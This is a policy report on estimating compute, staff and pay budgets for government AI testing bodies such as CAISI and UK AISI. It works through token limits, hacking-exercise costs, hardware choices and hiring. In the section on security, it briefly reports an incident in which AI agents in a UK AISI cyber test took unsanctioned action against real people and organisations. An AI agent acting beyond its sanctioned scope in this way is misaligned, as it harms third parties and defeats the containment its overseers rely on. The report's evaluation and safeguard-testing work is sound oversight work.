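| Hosting open-weight models | $20,000 (2 models, 8 GPUs and 500 hours each) | $160,000 (4 models, 16 GPUs and 1,000 hours each) | $960,000 (6 models, 32 GPUs and 2,000 hours each) |
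| Safeguard testing, all models | $60,000 ($5,000 each) | $500,000 ($25,000 each) | $3,000,000 ($100,000 each) |
| Research experiments | $100,000 (40,000 GPU-hours) | $1,000,000 (400,000 GPU-hours) | $2,000,000 (800,000 GPU-hours) |
| Failed runs | $19,500 (10%) | $492,000 (20%) | $5,244,000 (30%) |
| Total | $214,500 | $2,952,000 | $22,724,000 |

The middle case covers 20 models and costs just under $3 million, so it is one possible breakdown of the $3 million for compute in the invented chain for CAISI. For simplicity, every model gets the same tests. A real agency would calculate the cost separately for quick tests and in-depth studies.

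The high total is more than a hundred times the low one. For closed models alone, the ratio is 768 because the differences multiply, although no single term rises more than tenfold. The terms are unlikely to all be at their highest in the same year, so a committee learns more by starting from the middle case and changing one term at a time. Testing 30 models instead of 20 would add $876,000, and doubling the tokens per attempt would add $960,000.

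An adviser could also argue that the middle case is too high, because it assumes that every attempt uses its full 50 million tokens and costs $50. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the average attempt with that limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At $10 an attempt, the total would fall by $768,000. If the agency replies that newer models cost more, the committee could ask for last year's bills.

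### How hard the tester tries

Five of the terms describe a workload that somebody has to choose, and the choice affects the evaluation's result as well as its cost. UK AISI made this case in its briefing *More compute, more capability*, which MLex covered on 3 July 2026 in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*.

McFadyen and colleagues tested twelve models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six models on five public benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They ran ten on UK AISI's hacking exercises, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and five on "The Last Ones", with a limit of 100 million. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

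The researchers recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first solved each task, so they could work out what it would have scored under any lower token limit without running the test again. This method assumes that a model works the same way whatever its limit, which might not be true if it is told how many tokens it has left.

On the hacking exercises, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a token limit below 30 million. UK AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

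At the higher limit, the trend in progress over the past year also looked about 60% steeper. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at that limit, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

A government that saw only the low-budget result could therefore badly underestimate what an attacker might do with the same model. Even the 14-hour figure is probably too low, because all ten models McFadyen and colleagues tested on the hacking exercises were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens. The larger tests were also cheap. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of the 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model.

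The compute needed rises quickly after that. UK AISI found that each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. At that rate, gaining another five or so points would require a limit of 100 million tokens, and the next five would require 200 million.

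Across 289 cyber and software tasks, UK AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Its rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. This rule fits only the upper end of the measured range, so an agency would do better to budget from its own records.

More compute doesn't help with every evaluation. On a medical benchmark, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. On software tasks, the gain depends on the starting limit. The briefing reports a rise of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but testers often allow more than 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues started from the top of the range testers usually allow and found gains of only 1.3 points on one software benchmark and 0.3 on the other.

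In the hacking exercises, the researchers also told the model when it had succeeded. That is realistic for hacking, since an intruder can generally tell whether an attack has worked. It would be less realistic for biology, where someone would have to run an experiment to find out.

UK AISI would benefit if governments accepted that testing needs more compute, so a committee should seek independent evidence. Irregular, a security company that worked with UK AISI on the March study, found a similar pattern in its own private tests, although it limited steps instead of tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, provides evidence from mathematics.

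### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a model has to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at costs of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

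Epoch AI then made further, less systematic attempts with the same model, many of them with larger budgets. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems, using over $220,000 of compute. That is over $44,000 per problem solved, compared with roughly $10,000 in the original test.

The extra spending helped in two ways. Astra solved the two original problems on every attempt, but solved two of the others in only one of three attempts each. A single attempt at either of those two would probably have failed. The successful attempts also cost $363 and $617, so a $300 limit would have ruled them out. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Those 172 failures are some evidence that the 56 problems were beyond Astra at these budgets.

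They are weaker evidence about AI in general. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by somebody, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Newer models or different methods may explain this better than larger budgets do. The result still shows legislatures that a score of zero may be poor evidence of what a developer can do with its own models two months later.

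The test also went over budget for a reason that could affect any public tester. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used those of an older model. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the real prices were about twice as high. Attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had cost $545 to $572, and Epoch AI left out a third solution because it had cost $405. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at $300. At the real prices, the attempts would have cost about $36,000 to $38,000.

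Agencies that test models before release will often have to budget without knowing what a model will be priced at. They could ask the developer for the price in confidence, or take the price of the developer's most expensive current model and add a margin.

### When to stop

An agency could spend almost any sum on larger limits and more attempts, so it needs a rule for when to stop. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, suggests that a plain score is adequate when extra spending hardly changes it, provided the tester has spent a reasonable amount. If extra spending still raises the score, the tester has to take the spending into account when reporting the result. UK AISI is similarly trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether raising a model's limit still lets it solve harder tasks.

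Irregular proposes another measure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high when the limit is too low for the model to finish anything. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again as attempts that will fail anyway run for longer. The limit at which it is lowest is a sensible one for judging whether an attack would be worthwhile for an ordinary criminal. A hostile government might pay far more for one success, so tests for national security need higher limits.

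Agencies can also save money by stopping repeated tests early. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces free software that ends a series of attempts once the estimated success rate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, such as mathematics questions, it avoided between 57% and 97% of planned runs. UK AISI expects smaller savings where testers had planned fewer runs. Early stopping is riskier when success is rare, because one success in a hundred attempts may be what the tester is looking for. The software therefore requires more data before stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

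Extra spending can also be wasted. Hugging Face compares two AI agents on a web-browsing test. One cost $1,577 to run and got 40% of the tasks right, while the other cost $171 and got 42%. Higher compute costs alone are therefore no evidence that an agency has tested a model thoroughly.

### Falling prices and rising bills

A committee considering a multi-year request will hear that AI is getting cheaper and that testing it is getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for both in prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

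The price of computation can fall while the total bill rises, because the best models use far more computation. If the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the bill rises tenfold.

The fall in price helps a testing body less than it helps a business. It is the difference in price between the cheapest model that could reach a given score one year and the cheapest that could do so the next. A business can switch to the cheaper model, but an agency that has to test a particular model must pay that model's price. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing the price of an existing proprietary model.

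For a multi-year request, the different kinds of work therefore need different assumptions:

- An agency can often use any good enough model to grade answers or search records of past tests. If it spends $1 million on this in the first year, the same work might cost $100,000 to $200,000 in the second.
- For research on rented GPUs, the relevant trend is the price of hardware, which falls by about 30% a year according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Experiments that cost $1 million would cost about $700,000 a year later.
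- For tests of the newest models, $1 million would become $3 million to $18 million in the second year and $9 million to $324 million in the third.

The last range is too wide to budget from, and the trend behind it may not apply to a testing body. Gundlach and colleagues measured three public benchmarks that were often cheap to run, and left out newer tests in which agents work for hours. Their estimates are also uncertain. For the software benchmark, they could not rule out that the price of a given score had stayed the same or risen.

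An agency can still give a firm figure for the first year and say what it would do if costs tripled in the second, such as testing fewer models or lowering its limits. It should not promise that falling prices will offset the cost of a larger workload.

Falling prices are also a reason to test with large budgets now. If an attack costs $1,000 in tokens today and its price follows the same trend, it would cost $100 to $200 next year, when many more people could afford it. An agency that limits its test budgets to what criminals can currently afford would find out about the attack only when they do.

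### Four ways to obtain compute

Agencies can get compute through credits from developers, commercial cloud services, national research machines or their own hardware. They have fewer options for testing closed models, because the developer normally keeps the model's parameters and the agency has to send its tests to a service that the developer or a cloud partner runs. A national supercomputer cannot replace that service. In the middle case of the worked example, this limit applies to the $800,000 for testing closed models and most of the $500,000 for safeguard testing.

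The choice is wider for hosting open-weight models and for research. It also applies to what UK AISI calls supporting infrastructure, which includes somewhere to run untrusted code and a way to audit the requests researchers send to developers.

| Source | Cost | Independence | Security | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer credits | Free until the developer stops giving them | Weakest, because the developer can limit how much testing takes place | The developer can see the test questions | None, but credits may expire |
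| Commercial cloud | About $2.50 per H100-hour, on Hugging Face's assumption | Good, unless the cloud company also develops models | Depends on the contract and on who can reach the machines | None by the hour; a reservation costs the same used or unused |
| National research machine | Often free to the agency, because another public budget pays | Good with respect to developers, but other researchers compete for time | Sharing with outside users may rule out the most sensitive work | Other users can fill the gaps |
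| Owned secure hardware | A large payment at the start, then power, repairs and staff | Strongest | Strongest, because the agency can disconnect it from the internet | The agency pays for every unused hour |

If an agency pays the full price, the developer can still see the tests but can no longer ration them. Credits also hide the cost of testing from the legislature. If a developer gives an agency $800,000 of credits, that cost does not appear in the budget until the credits end, when the agency needs $800,000 at short notice.

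Cloud companies are not always neutral. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Microsoft both rents out computers and develops models, so one company could be a public tester's supplier, its research partner and a developer it has to test.

Security became a more pressing concern in 2026, when AI agents that UK AISI was running in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and described new security measures on 1 October. An agency testing an open-weight model can prevent such an attack by disconnecting its own hardware from the internet. With a closed model, it has to keep a connection to the developer and control everything else the agent can reach.

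Whether to buy hardware depends mainly on how much the agency would use it. Suppose, as another invented figure, that a server with eight GPUs costs $500,000 to buy and run for four years. The same money would rent 200,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each. The server could provide about 280,000 GPU-hours in four years, so buying would be cheaper than renting only if the agency used the server more than 71% of the time. An agency might still buy one for security, but it should give that as the reason instead of claiming a saving.

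### Priority is not a reservation

Governments sometimes offer a testing body priority access to a national supercomputer. This puts its jobs near the front of the queue but, unlike a guaranteed allocation, does not ensure a fixed amount of computing time by a fixed date. The testing body may still have to wait for other users' jobs to finish, or share the front of the queue with users such as weather forecasters or the armed forces. The agreement may also let the operator change the order of the queue.

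The difference matters because important models arrive at irregular intervals. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had observed. Open-weight models, the ones a national machine can run, may also arrive close together.

In the middle case, hosting four open-weight models takes 64,000 GPU-hours a year. Spread evenly over the year, that is about seven GPUs, which a national machine could easily spare. But if the agency has to report on a model within two weeks of its release, it needs about 48 GPUs for those two weeks. If it is promised 64,000 hours at some point in the year, it could receive all of them and still miss all four deadlines.

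A guarantee of 48 GPUs all year would solve this. It would provide about 420,000 GPU-hours, worth about $1.05 million, and the agency would need only 15% of them for hosting. Experiments could use the rest, since the middle case includes 400,000 GPU-hours for them, but staff would have to be able to interrupt an experiment whenever a new model arrived. A cheaper arrangement would guarantee 48 GPUs at two days' notice, for up to four two-week periods a year.

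### The figures a committee should require

A committee does not need to check the engineering behind a compute request. It can ask for these figures, with last year's actual numbers next to each estimate:

- The number of models the agency expects to test, with a range, and with closed and open-weight models counted separately.
- The tasks, attempts and token limit for each kind of test, and the tokens an average attempt really uses.
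- The average price per million tokens, and the price assumed for models that don't have one yet.
- Separate sums for hosting, safeguard testing, research and failed runs, each with a quantity such as GPU-hours.
- The share of tests in which the model was still improving when it reached the limit. If this is high, the agency may be underestimating the risk. If it is close to zero, the agency may be able to spend less.
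- The value of all credits and free machine time at market prices, and the date when each agreement ends.
- For any national machine or reservation, the number of GPUs guaranteed, the notice required, and the longest wait in the past year.
- The change in the total if the agency tested 50% more models, doubled its token limit or paid twice the price.

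## Estimating staff and test-building work

An agency can use the same workload to estimate both the staff and the compute it needs. However, it can rent more GPUs within days, while hiring and vetting a specialist can take months. A staffing estimate therefore has to allow for busy periods and vacancies as well as the total amount of work.

### From tasks to posts

The agency first lists the tasks, the hours each takes and the skill it needs. For each skill, it multiplies the hours by the number of tests and divides by the hours one person can work in a year, which gives the number of full-time equivalent (FTE) staff. It then adds people to cover the busiest periods, and posts to allow for vacancies.

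In the invented chain for CAISI, each of the 16 quick tests takes six people two weeks, or 480 staff hours. The table uses invented figures to divide those hours for a test that covers both cyber and biology.

| Task | Skill | Hours per test | FTE for 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the model and its tools, running the tests, repeating failed runs | Engineers | 160 | 1.6 |
| Reading the records of the cyber tests, checking for cheating, judging the danger | Cyber specialists | 160 | 1.6 |
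| Reading the biology results and judging the danger | Biologist | 80 | 0.8 |
| Planning, writing up the results, briefing other agencies | Team leader | 80 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 480 | 4.8 |

The last column assumes 1,600 working hours per person a year. A full-time employee is paid for 2,080 hours, but leave, public holidays, training and meetings take up the rest. If we divided by paid hours instead, the same tests would seem to need only 3.7 FTE, which the chain rounded up to 4. An agency that budgets on paid hours will be short of staff when people take leave.

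Evaluators spend much of their time reading. IFP describes them going through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. A larger compute budget allows more attempts per task, which gives staff more to read unless they read only a sample.

### When releases cluster

The average of 4.8 FTE understates the staff needed, because one test needs six people at once and two models released in the same week need twelve. A single team of six would be busy with quick tests for 32 weeks of the year. If the 16 releases came at random, about ten would arrive while the team was still testing an earlier model, and all ten results would miss a two-week deadline. A second team would cut late results to about two.

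Real releases may well cluster more than random ones would, because developers compete and sometimes respond to each other. For example, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026.

At the average cost of the staff in NIST's request, the second team would cost about $1.2 million a year. Twelve people can work 19,200 hours a year, and the quick tests would take 7,680 of those hours, leaving 60% of their time for building new tests. That work would stop whenever two models arrived together, so the agency should promise fewer new tests than the spare hours would otherwise allow.

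The average is most misleading for scarce skills. On average the agency needs less than one biologist, but it needs two when two tests run at once, and a third to cover leave and illness. On these figures, the two cyber specialists among NIST's 34 requested posts could handle only one quick test at a time, unless existing staff or contractors helped.

A legislature could also accept slower results. With a four-week deadline, one team would deliver about 11 of the 16 results on time, compared with 6 with a two-week deadline. The agency could keep the two-week deadline for models that look dangerous on a first check and allow four weeks for the others.

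The last step in the calculation is to allow for vacancies. If people stay for two years and the agency needs six months to replace each of them, a post is empty for six months in every 30, or 20% of the time. To have 12 people at work on average, the agency needs 15 posts. A request can therefore present the same workload as 4.8 FTE, 12 people or 15 posts, and a committee should ask which figure it uses.

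### Building the tests

Building tests is a separate workload from running them, and a request based only on the number of models to be tested leaves it out. The next table gives an invented estimate for a set of 60 hacking tasks.

| Stage | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing which skills to test, then writing and programming the tasks | 1,800 |
| Expert input | Outside specialists check that each task resembles a real attack | 300 |
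| Human baselines | Three skilled people attempt each task, for eight hours each | 1,440 |
| Validation | Trial runs with several models, to find faults and shortcuts | 960 |
| Total | | 4,500 |

That is 75 hours per task, or 2.8 FTE for the set. Some of these hours may appear in the budget as contracts instead of staff, especially those worked by outside experts and the people who provide the baselines.

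A human baseline measures how well people do on the same tasks and how long they take. Without one, an agency can report that a model solved 40 of 60 tasks but cannot easily explain what that would mean for a criminal who used the model. Baselines also take more time as models improve, because harder tests usually involve longer tasks. If each task took a skilled person 40 hours instead of eight, the baselines would need 7,200 hours and the whole set 10,260, more than twice the earlier total.

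In biology, testers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they need other evidence of how useful a model's help would be. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement from August 2026, describes one approach. The successful candidate will use published experiments, biological datasets, expert review and sometimes outside laboratories to judge whether a model's computational results would hold up in practice. The team already includes virologists, bacteriologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers and behavioural scientists, a mix of expertise that an agency can't replace by hiring more engineers.

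Validation is easy to cut because the effects of cutting it aren't visible at first. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its well-known benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. Specialists had written those problems, so a small public agency working to a deadline should expect to make mistakes too.

### How quickly tests wear out

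A test stops being useful for measuring the newest models once they can solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of the problems. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

METR had a similar problem with the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, which it measures at a 50% success rate instead of UK AISI's 80%. In May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, so METR could tell that the model was very capable, but not exactly how long its time horizon was.

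In its cost estimate for CAISI, IFP assumed that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". It therefore suggested hiring most of the engineers early and moving them to other work, such as running the tests, after the first wave. For tests of the newest models, the experience of METR and Epoch AI is strong evidence against that assumption. Replacing the 60 hacking tasks would take 900 hours a year, or about half an FTE, if they lasted five years, but nearly 3,900 hours a year, or 2.4 FTE, if they lasted 14 months.

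IFP's assumption is more reasonable for some of the work. Engineers can reuse the software that runs the tests, and a test that has become too easy for the best models can still show when a weaker open-weight model catches up. But a test may need replacing early if its questions leak. An agency should therefore state how long it expects each kind of test to last and how many it replaced last year.

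In the invented chain for CAISI, 12 of the 25 full-time-equivalent staff build and update tests, which costs about $2.4 million a year. A committee that treated this as a one-off cost would expect a saving in the second year that probably would not happen.

### What the jobs pay

Of the 29 technical posts in NIST's request, 19 have a salary of $143,913 and ten $169,279. The table compares these salaries with UK AISI's advertised pay for its chemical and biological team, converted at an assumed $1.30 to the pound, and with the salary in IFP's estimate.

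| Post | Annual salary |
|---|---|
| NIST, 19 technical posts | $143,913 |
| NIST, 10 technical posts | $169,279 |
| UK AISI, level 3 (lowest) | £65,000–£75,000 ($84,500–$97,500) |
| UK AISI, level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 ($136,500–$149,500) |
| UK AISI, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 ($162,500–$175,500) |
| UK AISI, level 7 (highest) | £145,000 ($188,500) |
| IFP's assumption for CAISI | $195,200 |

NIST's two salaries fall within UK AISI's levels 5 and 6, so the two governments pay senior technical staff about the same. UK AISI can pay more, and it can hire junior staff for much less.

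It reaches these figures by adding a "technical allowance" to a civil service salary. The basic salary never exceeds £74,605, and at level 7 the allowance makes up almost half of the total. AISI tells applicants that the allowance is an ordinary part of their pay. But the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the basic salary, so at level 7 it is worth about 15% of total pay.

The most important competition for staff comes from private companies. At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that government recruitment is difficult in general and harder still for testing experts, who could easily earn more elsewhere (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). IFP expects that, to compete, CAISI will have to pay its senior researchers and team leaders more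 than $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025.

NIST's request does not measure the pay gap with industry. Advertised salaries would be a poor guide, because AI companies often pay partly in shares. CAISI could give a committee anonymised figures on what its preferred candidates were earning or accepted elsewhere, and on how many turned down its offers because of pay.

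Raising all 29 technical salaries to IFP's figure would cost about $1.7 million a year including benefits, or a tenth of the requested increase. The same money would pay for about eight more people at NIST's average cost. CAISI would do better to raise pay if candidates keep refusing offers, and to hire the eight people if it can fill its posts at current salaries.

Kratsios told the committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Extra money would pay for more posts, but it would not by itself let CAISI exceed the legal limits on individual pay. Short tours also require constant recruitment. If each member of a team of twelve stays for two years, the agency has to replace six people every year.

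### Ways around ordinary hiring

CAISI's July 2026 vacancy notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, used direct-hire authority, which the government allows where there is a severe shortage of candidates. This authority lets NIST choose faster because it does not have to rate and rank applicants or give preference to veterans, but it does not raise the salary.

The notice also shows why a good candidate might hesitate. The agency may require a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". Someone leaving a secure, well-paid job would be taking a considerable risk.

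Agencies can also borrow staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or non-profit organisation can lend its staff to a federal agency, and other agencies can send their own employees on temporary "details". IFP regards both as stopgaps. If the lending agency is not reimbursed, a detail costs CAISI nothing, and the cost of the work appears in the lender's budget instead. The lender may also want its cyber specialist back just when a dangerous model comes out, because the lender will be dealing with the same model.

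Contractors can start quickly, and a company can pay them more than the government could. They suit work with a clear end, such as writing a set of tasks or providing human baselines. They are less suitable for judging whether a model is dangerous, because the agency has to defend that judgement after the contract ends. Contractors don't count towards an agency's FTE, so an agency that relies on them can look smaller than it is.

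### Fifteen experts

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI, under a slightly different name, a special hiring power. The version in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary appoint "critical technical experts" outside the normal rules on recruitment, grading and pay. It would cap their pay at the Vice President's salary, set under section 104 of title 3 of the US Code, which is well above both NIST's top figure and IFP's. The Secretary could appoint at most 15 such experts, about half the number of technical posts in NIST's request.

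Read literally, the limit could allow the whole centre only 15 new staff. It applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", and the same subsection also contains the Secretary's power to appoint the centre's ordinary officers and employees. The heading and the debate suggest that the committee meant to limit only the experts. It could remove the doubt by changing "subsection" to "paragraph".

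Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed removing the limit by deleting the sentence that contains it (Obernolte, 2026, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*). According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, he acknowledged that the right number was not yet clear and withdrew the amendment. The committee then approved the bill unanimously with the limit in place. The full House had not voted on it by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but Obernolte hoped for a vote on a combined bill in December.

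A minister who can appoint people outside the usual rules could reward allies instead of finding experts, and a small fixed limit reduces the damage. It is also easy to check. But the bill does not tie the limit of 15 to a workload, so it would stay the same even if CAISI had to test twice as many models. The limit also counts people instead of hours, so a professor who works one day a week would use up a whole place. Managers would probably save the places for their most senior recruits and use contractors for the rest, perhaps at a higher cost.

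A limit on the pay bill would give CAISI more flexibility. If Congress allowed it to spend $1 million a year on pay above the ordinary scale, CAISI could give 10 people an extra $100,000 each or 20 people an extra $50,000 each, depending on which skills it lacked. The British allowance would make such a limit simple to apply because it already separates the extra pay from the basic salary.

A pay-bill limit also has weaknesses. Its value falls as salaries rise, and an agency could spend most of it on two or three well-known experts. Congress could prevent the second problem by keeping a ceiling on individual pay. Because the bill's sponsor could not say how many experts CAISI needs, a limit on total extra pay with an individual ceiling seems the better choice, provided CAISI reports each year how many people receive the extra pay and for which skills.

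### What a workforce plan should disclose

H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report on CAISI that covers, among other things, "talent or personnel gaps" and ideas for recruitment. The report would go to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, but not to the appropriators, and it would not have to contain any staffing numbers. These figures would make it much more useful:

| Figure | How to give it | Problem it could reveal |
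|---|---|---|
| Filled posts and vacancies | By skill, on a fixed date, with borrowed staff and contractors listed separately | A nearly full team with no biologist |
| Time to hire | Typical number of days from advertisement to first day at work | Money for posts that will stay empty all year |
| Departures | Number by skill, with length of service | People leaving before they have learned the work |
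| Clearances | Number cleared at each level, number waiting, and the typical wait | Staff who can't work on classified tests |
| Ties to developers | Number who recently worked for a developer or hold its shares, and how often staff had to stand aside | Too few people who can test a particular company's model |

Security clearance affects how long hiring takes. UK AISI's biology post has six selection stages, from a written application to an interview with senior leaders. The successful candidate must then pass two levels of security vetting, the higher of which normally requires about ten years' residence in the UK. This rules out many foreign specialists, however much the institute pays. The United States has its own clearance rules. A committee should ask how many recruits can start useful work while they wait for clearance.

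Departures matter most when the people leaving are hard to replace. ABC News reports that CAISI has lost staff but doesn't give a number. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, Fall resigned after three months. Staff can also work elsewhere while still officially holding their posts. If the three senior officials in CNA's report moved to the White House but stayed on CAISI's payroll, CAISI's full-time equivalent (FTE) count would not change. A workforce plan should therefore list where people work and who directs them.

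Ties to developers are the most delicate item, because the people who best understand frontier models have often helped to build them. Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, lost the job within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, attributes this to the White House's discovery that he had worked for Anthropic. If CAISI excluded everyone with that kind of experience, it would shrink an already small field of candidates. It could instead use the confidential financial disclosures that its technical staff must file every year to keep people off tests of a former employer's models. The staffing estimate should then allow for staff who can't work on certain tests. If CAISI had only two cyber specialists and one had worked for the developer of the model being tested, only the other could work on that test.

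## Dividing resources among functions

An agency that has estimated how much staff and compute it needs still has to divide them among its functions. CAISI's managers could ask the same cyber specialist to write a new hacking test, run an old one on a new model or brief a security agency. If Congress votes a single sum for all three, it leaves that choice to the managers.

### What competes for the money

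| Function | Main costs | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Engineers and subject specialists | Money to run the tests while they are still hard enough |
| Running tests | Compute, engineers, and specialists to read the results | Up-to-date tests and access to models |
| Testing safeguards | People skilled at defeating them, and compute | Developers who will fix what the testers find |
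| Alignment research (how to make AI systems behave as intended) | Researchers and compute | Developers who will use the results |
| Monitoring trends | Analysts | Comparable test results over several years |
| Standards | Experienced technical staff, travel | Evidence about which methods work |
| Advising government | Senior staff with security clearance | Recent results, and officials who want them |
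| Outside grants | The grants themselves | Staff who can choose projects and judge the results |
| Support | Managers, lawyers, IT and security staff | The size and secrecy of everything else |

The same people can perform several of these functions. Engineers who build tests can usually run them too, and cyber specialists can also test safeguards. An agency that gave each function its own staff would pay for a lot of idle time.

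Different functions can also share some compute. Researchers can use an agency's GPUs for alignment experiments until an open-weight model arrives for testing. Credits from a developer are less flexible because they cover only the use of that developer's models.

Some functions are of little use unless the legislature funds them together. If a hacking test stayed useful for 14 months, as Tier 4 of the maths benchmark FrontierMath did, and the agency waited six months for money to run it, the delay would use up more than two-fifths of that time. Running the test without a specialist to interpret the results would also waste the compute.

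Grants need more staff time than they appear to, because somebody has to choose between applications and read what the grantees produce. The agency's own researchers are usually best able to do this, so a large grant programme takes time away from their own work.

Alignment research is the easiest function to separate from the others, because a university can do much of it without access to secret test questions or unreleased models. Since it isn't tied to any model's release date, an agency under pressure to test each new model could postpone it every year.

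### Rebuilding the $84 million estimate

IFP grouped the tasks that the administration has given CAISI into four workstreams and priced two versions of the centre. A "limited" CAISI, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests and write baseline standards but have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. An "equipped" one, at $84 million, could carry out all the tasks.

The four workstreams account for $52 million of the $84 million total, and the other $32 million comes from support staff and a few costs calculated as percentages. IFP multiplies a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, which gives about $351,000 per person. Dividing the cost of each workstream by that figure gives almost exactly 10, 70, 39 and 29 people, so the workstream totals appear to cover only staff.

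A later IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), gives the total staff as 184. IFP also published a spreadsheet of individual costs, but readers can calculate the $84 million without it, from IFP's rates and the staff total. Figures in the table are rounded.

| Item | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 10 | $3.5 million |
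| Developing evaluations and standards | 70 | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 39 | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 29 | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, operations and other support (the remainder) | 36 | $12.6 million |
| All staff | 184 | $64.7 million |
| Other overhead, at 10% of staff costs | | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants, at 10% of staff costs plus overhead | | $7.1 million |
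| Compute, at 8% of staff costs plus overhead | | $5.7 million |
| Total | | $83.9 million |

On the same rates, $26 million would pay for 57 people.

IFP says it based the number of support staff on a ratio of one for every six to ten technical staff. That would give 15 to 25 support staff for the 148 people in the workstreams, but the total of 184 includes 36 people outside the workstreams. Some of those 36 may be leaders or briefing staff.

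The 10% for other overhead may also count some costs twice. The 1.8 multiplier comes from NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, which should already include much of the overhead. Without the extra 10%, the total would be about $76 million.

The result depends heavily on pay. If all 184 people earned $143,913, the salary NIST proposes for most of its new technical posts, the same method would give $62 million.

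This estimate comes from IFP, which is advocating for Congress to provide the money and consulted people at evaluation organisations, whose field would benefit if CAISI grew. By August, Fist and colleagues were calling $84 million a minimum. They also cited a recommendation of $50–100 million from the America First Policy Institute, another think tank.

A committee should give little weight to IFP's calculation that the United States would spend $850 million a year if its AI testing centre received the same share of government spending as the British one, because a test of GPT-5.5 costs about the same whichever country runs it. The published rates are more useful because the committee can replace any it doubts.

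NIST's request shows why cost per person isn't enough to judge how a budget is divided among functions. The increase is $472,000 for each of the 34 new posts, close to IFP's $456,000 per person. But pay and benefits make up less than a third of NIST's increase, and would still be less than two-fifths if every post were paid for a full year. In IFP's budget they would make up nearly three-fifths, if benefits cost the same share of salary as at NIST. CAISI would buy much more of its work from outside under NIST's plan than under IFP's.

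### Compute as a share of payroll

IFP's 8% rule adds about $31,000 to the compute budget for each new employee, whether that person tests models or attends standards meetings. The 29 people who would share findings and work with industry add about $900,000 in total, although their work needs very little compute.

In the middle case of the worked compute example, doubling the tokens per attempt added $960,000 to the bill. The agency would need few, if any, new staff to run the longer attempts, but under IFP's rule it would have to hire 31 people to get the money.

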